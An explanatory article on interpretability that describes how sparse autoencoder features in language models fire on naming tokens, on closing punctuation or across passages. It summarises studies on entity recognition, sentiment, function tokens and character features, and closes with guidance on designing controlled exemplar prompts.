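# Where in a text a language-model feature fires: on the naming tokens, on the closing token or across the passage, and how to measure it

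## What a feature is and what it means for it to fire on a token

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that splits the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of units, which most papers call features and some call latents. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a particular bridge, a mistake in computer code or text about pets. Each feature has its own activation at every point in a text, so researchers can ask where it responds as well as what it responds to. A feature for beekeepers might respond at the word "beekeeper", at the full stop that ends the sentence, or throughout the paragraph.

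Take the sentence "The beekeeper closed the gate and went home." and an imaginary feature for beekeepers, with illustrative values:

| The | bee | keeper | closed | the | gate | and | went | home | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The row of numbers is the feature's activation trace for this prompt. A feature fires, or is active, at a token when its value there is above zero. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) calls an unbroken run of active tokens a firing episode. Its length is e − s + 1, where s and e are the positions of its first and last tokens. The trace above has one episode of three tokens and another of a single token. Most episodes in real models are short. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the 1,000 most active features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found a mean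 episode length of 1.1 tokens at the bottom of the network, rising to 1.8 further up.

### Tokens and what each position can contain

The columns of the table are tokens, the pieces a model's tokenizer cuts text into before the model processes it. Common words are usually one token. Rarer words are split into subword pieces, as "beekeeper" is here into "bee" and "keeper". Another model's tokenizer might keep the word whole or split it into three. The tokens that spell the concept form the naming span.

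A feature's measured activation on a word can depend on which subword piece represents the word. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) matches subword pieces to words by character position and uses the leftmost piece's activations for the whole word. Applied to the trace above, that rule would return 1.2 and discard the 6.8.

For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is several thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. It starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer then takes the vector as input and adds to it. One part of the layer works on each position separately, and the other part, attention, brings in information from other positions.

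The models discussed here use causal attention, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. As Cagnetta and Acevedo point out, the vector at the first token therefore depends only on that token at every layer. In the example, the vector at "The" cannot reflect the beekeeper. At "bee", the word could still turn out to be something else, and the name is complete only at "keeper". The eligible positions are those from the start of the naming span onward. Earlier text can hint at a beekeeper, for example by mentioning a veil or a smoker, and a feature may fire on those hints, but not on a name that has not yet appeared.

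A beekeeper feature could fire on any token after "keeper", because attention can carry information about the beekeeper forward to "gate", "home" or the full stop. There is evidence that models do store such information at particular positions.

### From a vector to an activation

The SAE takes the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer and computes two things:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

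x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the vector, which has d numbers. The encoder matrix W_enc has m rows and d columns, with one row for each of the m features, and m is usually much larger than d. The encoder bias b_enc adds one number per feature. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, giving f, a list of m non-negative activations, most of them zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has d rows and m columns, and each column is one feature's direction in the model's activity. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, then sums the results and adds another bias, b_dec, to produce x̂, an approximate copy of x.

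The activation of feature i at token t is f_i = max(0, w_i · x_t + b_i), where w_i is the feature's encoder row, x_t is the vector at that token and b_i is the feature's bias. Suppose the bias is −0.8. At "keeper", the product w_i · x_t is 7.6, so the activation is 6.8. At "gate", the product is 0.5 and the sum is −0.3, so the activation is zero. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats the encoder row and the decoder column as a pair, since the row determines when the feature fires and the column determines what it then adds to the vector.

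Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping the number of active features low. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and x̂ explained at least 65% of the variance in x. The paper reports each activation multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder column. That length is the same at every token, so it rescales a feature's trace without changing its shape.

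A zero in the trace means that the feature fell short of its threshold at that token, though the vector may still have a component in the feature's direction. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how closely vectors aligned with a feature's direction after the feature had fired. The alignment stayed above its average level for some time, and how long varied widely between features. The pressure to keep few features active can therefore make a trace start and stop more abruptly than the underlying activity does.

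Neither equation contains a neighbouring token. A standard SAE encodes each position separately, as if the rest of the text did not exist, although the vector it encodes already has the preceding context mixed in. If the beekeeper feature fires on the full stop, then the model itself had put something about the beekeeper into the full stop's vector before the SAE came into play. The whole practice of localising features rests on this property, and several newer designs give it up:

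- Luo and colleagues' own variant gives each feature a state that decays from token to token, h_t = λh_(t−1) + (1 − λ)a_t, where a_t is the fresh activation and λ a learned number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, one isolated activation of 10 leaves 1.0, then 0.9, then 0.81, a long tail that comes from the autoencoder's own arithmetic.
- *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a training objective that makes part of the features take similar values on adjacent tokens.
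- *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) computes one activation for a whole 128-token stretch, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) works with an average over a whole turn of conversation. Neither yields a per-token trace, so there is no position to find.

### Three patterns

Below are three imaginary features on the same sentence. All of them have something to do with the beekeeper.

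| Pattern | The | bee | keeper | closed | the | gate | and | went | home | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-span | 0 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Final-token | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| Diffuse | 0 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

In the identity-span pattern, a feature fires mainly on the naming tokens. The best-known feature of roughly this kind is Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge. The most extreme examples are features that respond to a single vocabulary item and its variants. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analyzed 3.5 million features across five models and found that these features cluster at the very bottom of the network, where little context has yet reached the token.

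In the final-token pattern, the feature fires on the last token of the sentence or prompt, wherever the name appears. If the example is rewritten as "The gate was open when the beekeeper went home.", the feature still fires on the full stop. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for addition in computer code that fires at the end of any function definition that performs addition. The position alone proves little, however, because Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found features that track how far the current token is from the last full stop, whatever the text is about. They counted a feature as position-tracking when its rank correlation with that distance, or with the distance from a paragraph or text boundary, exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. A peak at the end of the beekeeper sentence is therefore evidence that the feature responds to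 beekeepers only if the peak disappears when the beekeeper is removed from the sentence.

A diffuse feature is active across many tokens, with no single position dominating. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a feature for text about pets and observed that features in its family often stay active for almost the entire context. Templeton and colleagues' code-error feature is nearly diffuse too, since it fires almost continuously once a misspelt variable name has appeared.

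These names are working labels, not a standard taxonomy. The nearest published scheme is from Kissane and colleagues, who trained their SAEs on the output of attention layers rather than the residual stream, and it groups features differently. Besides "high-level context" features like the one for pets, it includes "local context" features, which stay active for a short stretch with a clear end. Their example is active inside questions that begin with "Which" and stops at the question mark. Such a feature looks diffuse within the question, but on a full page it is a narrow band that covers no name. They also describe induction features, which fire on a token that appeared earlier just before a particular word. For example, after "blackboard", a later "black" activates a feature that predicts "board". Induction features fit none of the three patterns well.

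A single feature can also mix patterns. The addition feature fires both on the names of functions that add numbers and at the ends of their definitions, so it belongs in two rows of the table. It is safer to measure how much of a feature's activation falls on the name, on the last token and elsewhere than to assign the feature to a single pattern.

### Diffuse within a prompt, dense across a corpus

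"Diffuse" describes the shape of one trace. It differs from "dense", which papers on SAEs use to describe how often a feature fires over a large body of text. Sun and colleagues call a feature dense when it is active on more than a tenth of all tokens.

Whether a feature is diffuse within a text does not determine whether it is dense across a corpus. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each, and ten of the texts are about pets. A pets feature that fires on 80 tokens in each of those ten texts and nowhere else is active on 800 of the 100,000 tokens, or 0.8%. It is very diffuse but far from dense. A feature that fires on 12 scattered punctuation marks in every text is active on 12% of tokens and counts as dense, though its trace on any one text would show only isolated spikes.

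Mistakes happen where the two overlap. A feature that is on for half of all tokens will look equally diffuse in a passage about beekeeping and one about tax law. Dense features that Sun and colleagues found in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B are a more awkward case. They stay on for long consecutive chunks of text and seem to track whatever the current topic is. One pair at layer 12 appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Someone who saw only the first text might well have labeled one of these features "casinos".

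Cagnetta and Acevedo separate how often a feature fires from when it fires by shuffling the token positions within each text. This preserves the number of tokens each feature fires on but randomizes their order. A feature that fires at random on a fraction f of tokens fires in runs with a mean length of 1/(1 − f), which is 1.11 tokens at f = 0.1 and 2 at f = 0.5. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean run length was between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens at every layer after shuffling but reached 1.8 in the original order, so frequency alone does not explain the longer runs. For a single prompt, a matching text without the concept can serve as a similar control.

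### What depends on the answer

Where a feature fires matters most obviously for its label. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and a text about beekeeping is full of the word "beekeeper", so the same examples fit the labels "beekeeping" and "the word beekeeper" equally well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) suggests how often the narrower kind of label might apply. For each candidate feature, it computed the share of total activation that came from the feature's thirty strongest tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of features drew more than half their activation from those thirty. This shows that a few words can account for much of an apparently abstract feature's activation, but it doesn't show where in a sentence the feature fires, because the score counts vocabulary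 items rather than positions.

A feature's firing pattern also determines where to look for it. To check whether their SAEs had a feature for a given concept, Templeton and colleagues fed in a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and looked at the features active on the final token. That token is also the end of the name, so the method finds both identity-span and final-token features but cannot distinguish them. If the phrase continues with "went home." and the features are read at the full stop, most identity-span features will no longer be active. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents the character it is playing, using positions chosen in advance: five tokens at the boundary between the user's turn and the reply, plus the words "you" and "I". At the last of the boundary tokens, a newline just before the reply, 18 features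 passed the study's filters at layer 9 and 90 at layer 22. A feature that fired only on the character's name would not have been in the sample.

The effect of an intervention also depends on position. The standard test of whether a feature matters is ablation, which sets its activation to zero and so subtracts its contribution from the residual stream. Ablation does nothing where the activation is already zero. Ablating the table's identity-span feature at the full stop would remove only 0.4 of a total activation of 9.3, so an unchanged output would be weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter. Steering, which adds a feature's direction to the vector, has an effect even where the feature is inactive, but that effect still depends on position. Danilov and colleagues found four features that, when steered, make the model drop an assigned character and comment on the task as an assistant.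 In longer conversations where the character was already established, three of the four still worked, but only when the steering covered at least part of a later user turn.

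## What the model holds at names, at closing tokens and across a passage

A beekeeper feature's pattern (identity-span, final-token or diffuse) depends partly on where the model stores what it has inferred about the beekeeper. Researchers studying how models recall facts, judge sentiment and play characters have found information at names, at closing tokens and across passages, though few of their experiments were designed to locate features.

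### Names

A model has to assemble a name from its pieces, and it can finish only at the last one, such as "keeper" in "beekeeper" or "Men" in the film title *12 Angry Men*.

Models also gather facts about the subject at that last piece. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, credit Meng and colleagues (2022) with showing that the early layers matter for processing the subject, and Geva and colleagues (2023) with identifying attention heads that later extract particular facts. An attention head is one of several units in a layer's attention, each of which moves its own selection of information between positions. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B. For the prompt "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", it works roughly as follows:

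1. Early attention heads copy the earlier pieces of the title into its last token, "Men".
2. The early layers add what the model has stored about the film to the vector at "Men".
3. Later attention heads carry the relevant fact from "Men" to "by", where the model predicts the director's name.

Their evidence comes from activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. The clean run uses a subject the model has facts about, as in "LeBron James joined the", and the corrupted run uses one it doesn't, as in "Wilson Brown joined the". The researchers save the vector at "James", substitute it for the vector at "Brown" in the same layer, and let the corrupted run continue. They then calculate how much of the original prediction has come back:

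recovered = logit difference in the patched run / logit difference in the clean run

A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token. Here the logit difference is the score for "Lakers", the clean run's answer, minus the score for "Warriors", the corrupted run's answer. A value of 1 means the patched run scores "Lakers" above "Warriors" by as much as the clean run did.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and two of the heads that extract facts are at layers 18 and 20. When the subject is the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the head at layer 20 promotes "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers". When the subject is the song "Boombastic", the same head promotes "reggae" and "Jamaican". A feature for the subject should therefore fire at the end of the name from fairly early in the network. A feature for a fact about the subject, such as basketball, could also appear at the end of the prompt after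 these heads have run.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model registers when it has facts about a named entity. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 complete statements about them. They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that the labels are somewhat noisy, because a model can guess a fact correctly about an unfamiliar player or miss the few facts tested about a familiar one.

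At each layer, they ran an SAE on the vector at the last token of the name and recorded which features were active. They gave every feature a separation score:

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

A feature's s_known score is f_known − f_unknown, where f_known is the fraction of known entities on which the feature fires and f_unknown is the fraction of unknown entities on which it fires. Its s_unknown score is f_unknown − f_known. If a feature fired on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown players, its s_known for players would be 0.85.

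To find features that work for any type of entity, they took each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, then chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that scored 0.85 on players but 0.10 on songs would be ranked by its 0.10. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large collection of text.

The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of Gemma 2 2B and then leveled off. The top known-entity feature fires on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown-entity feature fires on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity features fired on them more often and the known-entity features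 less often.

The selection used one position per prompt, the last token of the name, so a high separation score shows that a feature distinguishes names at that token, but not whether it stays on afterwards. Unlike the beekeeper feature, these features mark a name as familiar or unfamiliar without identifying whose name it is. An identity-span pattern therefore doesn't prove that a feature represents a particular identity.

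The researchers used these features to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. They replaced the vector x with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength, and chose α so that αd was about twice as long as x. With the unknown-entity direction, the model declined to answer almost every question. With the known-entity direction, it declined slightly less often than without steering, and in one example it invented a birth date for the nonexistent player Wilson Brown. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply.

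The SAEs were trained on the base model, before the chat training that encourages such refusals, so chat training seems to have used a signal that was already there. Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The refusal experiment steered both the last token of the name and the closing tokens of the user's turn, so it can't isolate the name's contribution. Another experiment in the same paper steered only the last token of the name and measured how strongly later heads attended to it. The unknown-entity direction reduced that attention even for known names, and the known-entity direction increased it. The effect was strongest in the heads that extract facts.

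Ferrando and colleagues then compared the top features with ten random features on 100 prompts. The table shows how often, out of ten comparisons, the top feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
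| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The weak result for Gemma 2 9B applies only to its top-ranked unknown-entity feature, as the second-ranked one succeeded in nine comparisons. Overall, the results are good evidence that later layers use information stored at the end of a name, but they all concern proper names. When a tokenizer splits a common noun such as "beekeeper", the model must also combine the pieces, but assuming that it gathers facts about beekeepers in the same way is an extrapolation.

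### Commas and full stops

A model can use a comma or full stop, which has almost no meaning of its own, to store a summary of the text before it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, discovered this while studying how two older families of open models, GPT-2 and Pythia, represent positive and negative opinions. They found a single direction in the residual stream, with positive sentiment at one end and negative at the other, by comparing the vectors of a few dozen adjectives rather than by using an SAE.

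In one test, Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small short reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The model looked back from the last token directly to the adjective and the verb, but two attention heads at layer 7 of 12 also collected the sentiment at the second "movie", and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif. The token that holds the summary can therefore be a noun as well as a punctuation mark.

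They measured the role of commas in Pythia 2.8B with stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the story breaks off after "John feels very". They compared the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous", then replaced the internal values at selected tokens with values from a matching story in which the preferences were reversed. They kept the attention patterns fixed, since the replacement could otherwise have reduced the model's attention to the commas.

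| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole preference phrases, including the commas | −75% |
| Only the words before the commas | −38% |
| Only the commas | −37% |

The two commas carried about as much of the usable sentiment as all the words before them.

Punctuation became more important as more text followed each preference. In a version of the stories with full stops, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each preference, such as a sentence about John's red hat. They divided the effect of replacing the full stops by the effect of replacing the phrases before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no irrelevant text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. If the same holds for other concepts, very short test sentences will understate how much a model relies on closing tokens.

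They also tried real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy to 62% and cut the logit difference by 71%. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82% and cut the logit difference by 18%. Removing random directions, even from every token, changed either measure by less than 1%.

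Commas account for almost half of the effect when it is measured by accuracy (18 of 38 points), but only about a quarter when it is measured by logit difference (18 of 71). Even the smaller figure is substantial, because the researchers did not select for reviews in which a comma follows the opinion.

### Function tokens

Sentiment belongs to a whole clause, so these results don't show that a model stores a named subject at the full stop. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, come closer to that question. They define function tokens as the 122 most frequent tokens in a large training corpus, which make up 40% of its text. Most of these 122 are punctuation marks, articles, prepositions and conjunctions. They call all the others content tokens.

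The researchers recorded the activations of three features in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, one for Russia, one for the UK and one for speaking Chinese. The prompt was "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?", followed by an instruction to answer directly. The Chinese feature first fired at "Chinese" and the Russia feature at "Russia". Function tokens such as the colon, "the" and the newline then reactivated features from the earlier text. When the researchers changed "Russia" to "UK", the same function tokens activated a different combination of features. A trace like this combines two patterns, a spike on the name and later spikes on function tokens.

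Zhang and colleagues changed the model's answers by steering only the final newline. When the prompt asked where Mount Fuji is, the model's answer was normally "Japan". Switching on the Chinese feature produced the same answer in Chinese, and switching on the Russia feature produced "Russia". With the Russia feature on, a request to name a university produced Moscow State University, so the feature does more than insert the word "Russia". The experiment covered only three features and a handful of prompts, but it shows that information about a named country can affect the answer from a token that doesn't name it.

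They also counted how many features each token can activate. They ran 10,000 documents, about 5 million tokens, through the base version of Gemma 2 9B and applied SAEs with about a million features each at three of its 42 layers. A token counted as covering a feature if it activated that feature at least once. The table gives the share of active features covered.

| Tokens | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
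|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23% | 51% | 37% |
| Full stop and comma | 32% | 62% | 50% |
| Ten most frequent tokens | 49% | 76% | 68% |

These totals partly reflect how common the tokens are, because a token that appears hundreds of thousands of times has many more chances to activate a feature than a rare word does. Frequency doesn't explain the differences between layers, because the documents were the same at all three. The full stop's coverage more than doubles between layers 9 and 20, as expected if the model has gathered much of the sentence's content at the full stop by the middle of the network. Some of the difference may also come from each layer having its own SAE.

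Zhang and colleagues think this behavior comes from training. A content token is hard to predict right after a function token, because the next phrase could go in many directions. In an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch, the average loss (a measure of prediction error) was 4.27 for these predictions, 3.08 when one content token followed another, and below 2 when the next token was a function token. Having relevant context available at "the" or a full stop improves the model's predictions there, so training should favor making it available at those tokens. The loss figures fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

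### Turn boundaries and pronouns

Chat models have additional closing tokens, the markers that end the user's turn and open the model's reply. When the model reaches them, it has processed the whole question and is about to answer.

Ferrando and colleagues searched one of these tokens for signs of an upcoming mistake. Using the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, they compared each feature's activation before correct and wrong answers, leaving out questions the model declined to answer. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher activation than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 would be chance. On ordinary web text, the same feature fires in the middle of sentences, on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed. Researchers who had seen it only at turn boundaries might have called it a final-token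 feature.

Danilov and colleagues' study of Gemma 3 4B's characters relies more heavily on turn boundaries, along with the words "you" and "I". They chose the boundary tokens partly because earlier work had found that the token just before a reply predicts the emotion the model will express. They filtered out features that were rarely active, fired about equally in every setting or had no consistent steering effect, as well as boundary features that depended on the exact wording of the instruction. This left 108 of 11,755 features at layer 9, 225 of 31,357 at layer 17 and 196 of 26,364 at layer 22.

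The newline just before the reply accounts for most of the growth after layer 9. Its count of remaining features had risen from 18 to 83 by layer 17, halfway up the 34-layer model. Many of the new features concerned the character the model was about to play. Across all the positions studied, the number of features that set a tone, such as childlike or formal, rose from 5 at layer 9 to 48 at layer 17. The number that introduced a subject, such as teaching or heavy machinery, rose from 2 to 24 over the same layers, then to 42 at layer 22. A search at the final newline for features tied to a character's identity would therefore find many more in the middle layers than near the bottom.

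A system prompt might name a character once, after which the user refers to it as "you" and the model refers to it as "I". Among the features that passed the filters, 7 at layer 9, 19 at layer 17 and 8 at layer 22 were most active at "you". An analysis that counts only the original name as the naming span would treat activation on these pronouns as activation away from the identity.

The study can't show how localized any of these features is. If a feature was active at several of the chosen positions, the researchers kept only the measurements from the one with the highest average activation. For "you" and "I", they used the strongest occurrence in each sample. These choices suit a study of what the features do, but they discard most of the information about where else the features fire.

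### Across a passage

For two of the features, however, Danilov and colleagues also looked at every token. Both are at layer 9, and steering either one shifts the model between speaking as a character and speaking as an assistant that describes the character. Feature 4360 is active on only 1–3% of tokens and is strongest at the newline before the reply, while feature 133 is active on 21–43% of tokens and stays on for continuous stretches of a character's speech.

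When each feature fires may explain the difference. When the user asked for a story, both features fired in every sample. When the user supplied the opening of a story for the model to continue, feature 133 still fired in every sample, but feature 4360 fired in only 20.5%. Feature 4360 seems to fire when a user requests a story or a role, while feature 133 fires during the performance itself. Two features with similar effects on behavior can therefore have different firing patterns, one on the final token and the other diffuse.

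Feature 133 also illustrates why a model might keep some information active across a passage. The model predicts a next token at every position, and the character's voice affects all of those predictions. The subject of a passage about beekeeping could also affect predictions throughout, which would explain why a beekeeping feature might fire on words such as "gate" and "home".

Some information is useful in almost any text, and it can produce dense features. Researchers had suspected that such features were errors introduced by SAE training. To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and identified the subspace its dense features span. They removed that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features.

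The new SAE developed very few dense features, whereas the comparison SAE still had many. The result was the same with about 16,000 and about 33,000 features, and training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense features. If the training procedure created dense features, the new SAE should have developed a new set, so the density comes from the model's own activity, at least at this layer.

Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. SAE activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a signal that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. Each feature's trace may show long stretches of activity with gaps between them, even though the signal is present throughout.

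Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features they could explain into six groups. Two of them are especially relevant to diffuse patterns:

- **Position features** that track distance within a sentence or paragraph are most common before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the text appear at all depths. The paragraph features respond to real changes of paragraph, since adding extra line breaks doesn't affect them.
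- **Context-binding features** are the middle-layer ones that stay on for long chunks of text and seem to follow the current topic.

To test whether a context-binding feature's meaning changes between texts, the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B towards one feature or the other in an opposite pair as it continued a text. Another language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled more. It found 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 53–80% unclear when they came from other texts, which suggests that the meaning depends on the text.

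The remaining groups can also complicate a search for a concept:

- **Meaningful-word features** respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, mostly in the early layers. In the beekeeper sentence, such a feature might fire on "keeper", "closed", "gate", "went" and "home". In a prompt that contained only the name, it could pass for an identity-span feature.
- **Alphabet features** make the model more or less likely to produce tokens that start with a certain letter. They account for about 20% of the dense features at layer 25.
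- **Nullspace features** use directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Some of them instead adjust how confident the model is, by making its probabilities more concentrated or more spread out. They make up about 40% of the dense features at layer 25.
- **PCA features** follow the single direction along which the model's vectors vary most. Their meaning is generally unclear.

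This classification covers less than half of the dense features, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of several sparse features. It also doesn't explain diffuse features that are rare across a corpus, such as the one for text about pets. Feature 133 is a better comparison for those, because it was active in only 4.3% of the samples in which Gemma answered as an ordinary assistant.

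### What to expect at each depth

The table below combines these results into predictions. No single study examined all the mechanisms in one model, and the same layer number corresponds to different relative depths in different models. Layer 9 is about a third of the way up Gemma 2 2B but about a quarter of the way up Gemma 3 4B. Some patterns are inferences from experiments that didn't record complete traces.

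The predictions imply that a concept's features can fire in different parts of a text at different layers of the same model. At a low layer, features for the beekeeper might fire mainly on "keeper", while at a middle layer other features for him or her fire on the full stop. Any claim about where in a text a model represents a concept should therefore specify the layer.

| Mechanism | Expected pattern | Depth | Evidence |
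|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the pieces of a name | Identity-span, strongest on the last piece | Early layers | Ferrando and colleagues |
| Registering a name as known or unknown | Identity-span, on the last piece | Strongest from about layer 9 of 26 | Ferrando and colleagues |
| Extracting a fact for the answer | Final-token, for features that represent the fact | From about layer 18 of 26 | Ferrando and colleagues |
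| Summarizing a clause | Peaks on commas, full stops and some later nouns | About layer 7 of 12 | Tigges and colleagues |
| Reactivating earlier features | Spikes on the name and on later function tokens | Broadest at layer 20 of 42, among three layers tested | Zhang and colleagues |
| Preparing a reply | Final-token, at the newline before the reply | Mostly from layer 17 of 34 | Danilov and colleagues |
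| Keeping up a character's voice | Diffuse across the character's speech | Layer 9 of 34 | Danilov and colleagues |
| Tracking position in a sentence or paragraph | Diffuse, with a gradual rise or fall that can resemble a final-token peak | Mostly before layer 10 of 26 | Sun and colleagues |
| Following the current topic | Diffuse across long chunks | Middle layers of 26 | Sun and colleagues |
| Adjusting confidence or the next token's first letter | Dense, with no fixed relation to the concept | Last layers of 26 | Sun and colleagues |

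## Preparing the exemplar prompts and recording the activations

Recording mistakes and prompts that are too similar can both confirm predictions like these by accident, and both are easier to prevent than to correct. If every test sentence begins with "The beekeeper" and ends with a full stop, a feature that tracks position in the sentence will look as if it tracks the beekeeper. A recording can mislead in the same way if the software returns a filler token as the end of the prompt.

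### Six kinds of prompt

An exemplar set is a group of short texts that differ as little as possible except in whether, where and how the concept appears. Here is one for "beekeeper":

| Kind | Prompt | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Named early | The beekeeper closed the gate and went home. | Activation on the name and activation on the full stop |
| Named early, longer tail | The beekeeper closed the gate and went home. The rain had stopped by then, and the street was quiet apart from a radio in an upstairs window. | A brief after-effect of the name and a diffuse pattern |
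| Implied | She put on her veil, lit the smoker and lifted the frames out of the hive. | The concept and the word |
| Irrelevant sense | The password beekeeper opened the file and it loaded at once. | The meaning and the spelling |
| Absent | The goalkeeper closed the gate and went home. | The concept and the shape of the sentence |
| Name last | The person who closed the gate and went home was the beekeeper | Not identity-span and final-token, which coincide here |

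In the first prompt, six tokens separate the name from the full stop, so identity-span and final-token features peak in clearly different places. (This assumes one token per word, except two each for "beekeeper" and "goalkeeper".) The second prompt adds 21 tokens. A feature that stays on for five tokens after the name covers 5 of the 7 remaining tokens in the first prompt, but only 5 of 28 in the second. The added text also makes final-token features more likely to appear, since Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia 2.8B relied more on full stops as more text followed them. The second prompt has two full stops, so it can also distinguish a feature that fires at the end of the beekeeper's sentence from one that fires at the end of the text.

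The tail has to be neutral. A mention of honey or a hive could trigger the feature again, which would make the trace look diffuse even if the earlier activation had not persisted.

The pair also tests the software, because the second prompt begins with the whole of the first. In a causal model, later text can't affect the activations on earlier tokens, so the activations on the ten shared tokens should agree, apart from rounding. A larger difference means something is wrong with the recording.

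The implied prompt avoids both "bee" and "keeper", so it shows whether the feature fires without the name. Because it has no naming span, it can't show how much activation falls on the name. Several implied prompts with different cues are useful, since a feature that fires on "hive" may just represent hives. Paraphrase and injection tests provide further evidence on whether the feature depends on the name.

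In the password prompt, the word is still lower case and preceded by a space, so the tokenizer should split it into the same pieces. A boat called *Beekeeper* would be a worse test, since many tokenizers split capitalized words differently. If a feature fires as strongly when the word is a password as when it describes a person, the feature may respond only to the spelling. But the model could also be representing the occupation when it processes the password, so this result alone isn't enough to tell.

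The absent prompt should match the first one token for token, so that a researcher can subtract one trace from the other at each position. "Goalkeeper" works if the tokenizer splits it into "goal" and "keeper". It also shares the token "keeper" with "beekeeper", which helps identify features that respond to "keeper" in any word. A second absent prompt with an unrelated occupation, such as "plumber", shows the activations without that shared token. Any activation that remains at the full stop in both versions does not depend on the mention of beekeepers.

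Some automated tools for studying features include such controls. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find the feature for a given concept, compares each feature's activation on texts about the concept with its activation on negative and neutral texts. *SAGE* (2025), an agent that explains features by testing hypotheses on new texts, must include at least one hypothesis about what the feature does not respond to.

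#### Why the name should not come last

The sixth prompt looks like a natural test for a final-token feature, but it can't identify one. Here are illustrative activations for the identity-span and final-token features introduced earlier:

| Feature | Named early, at "keeper" | Named early, at the full stop | Name last, at "keeper" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-span | 6.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Final-token | 0.5 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

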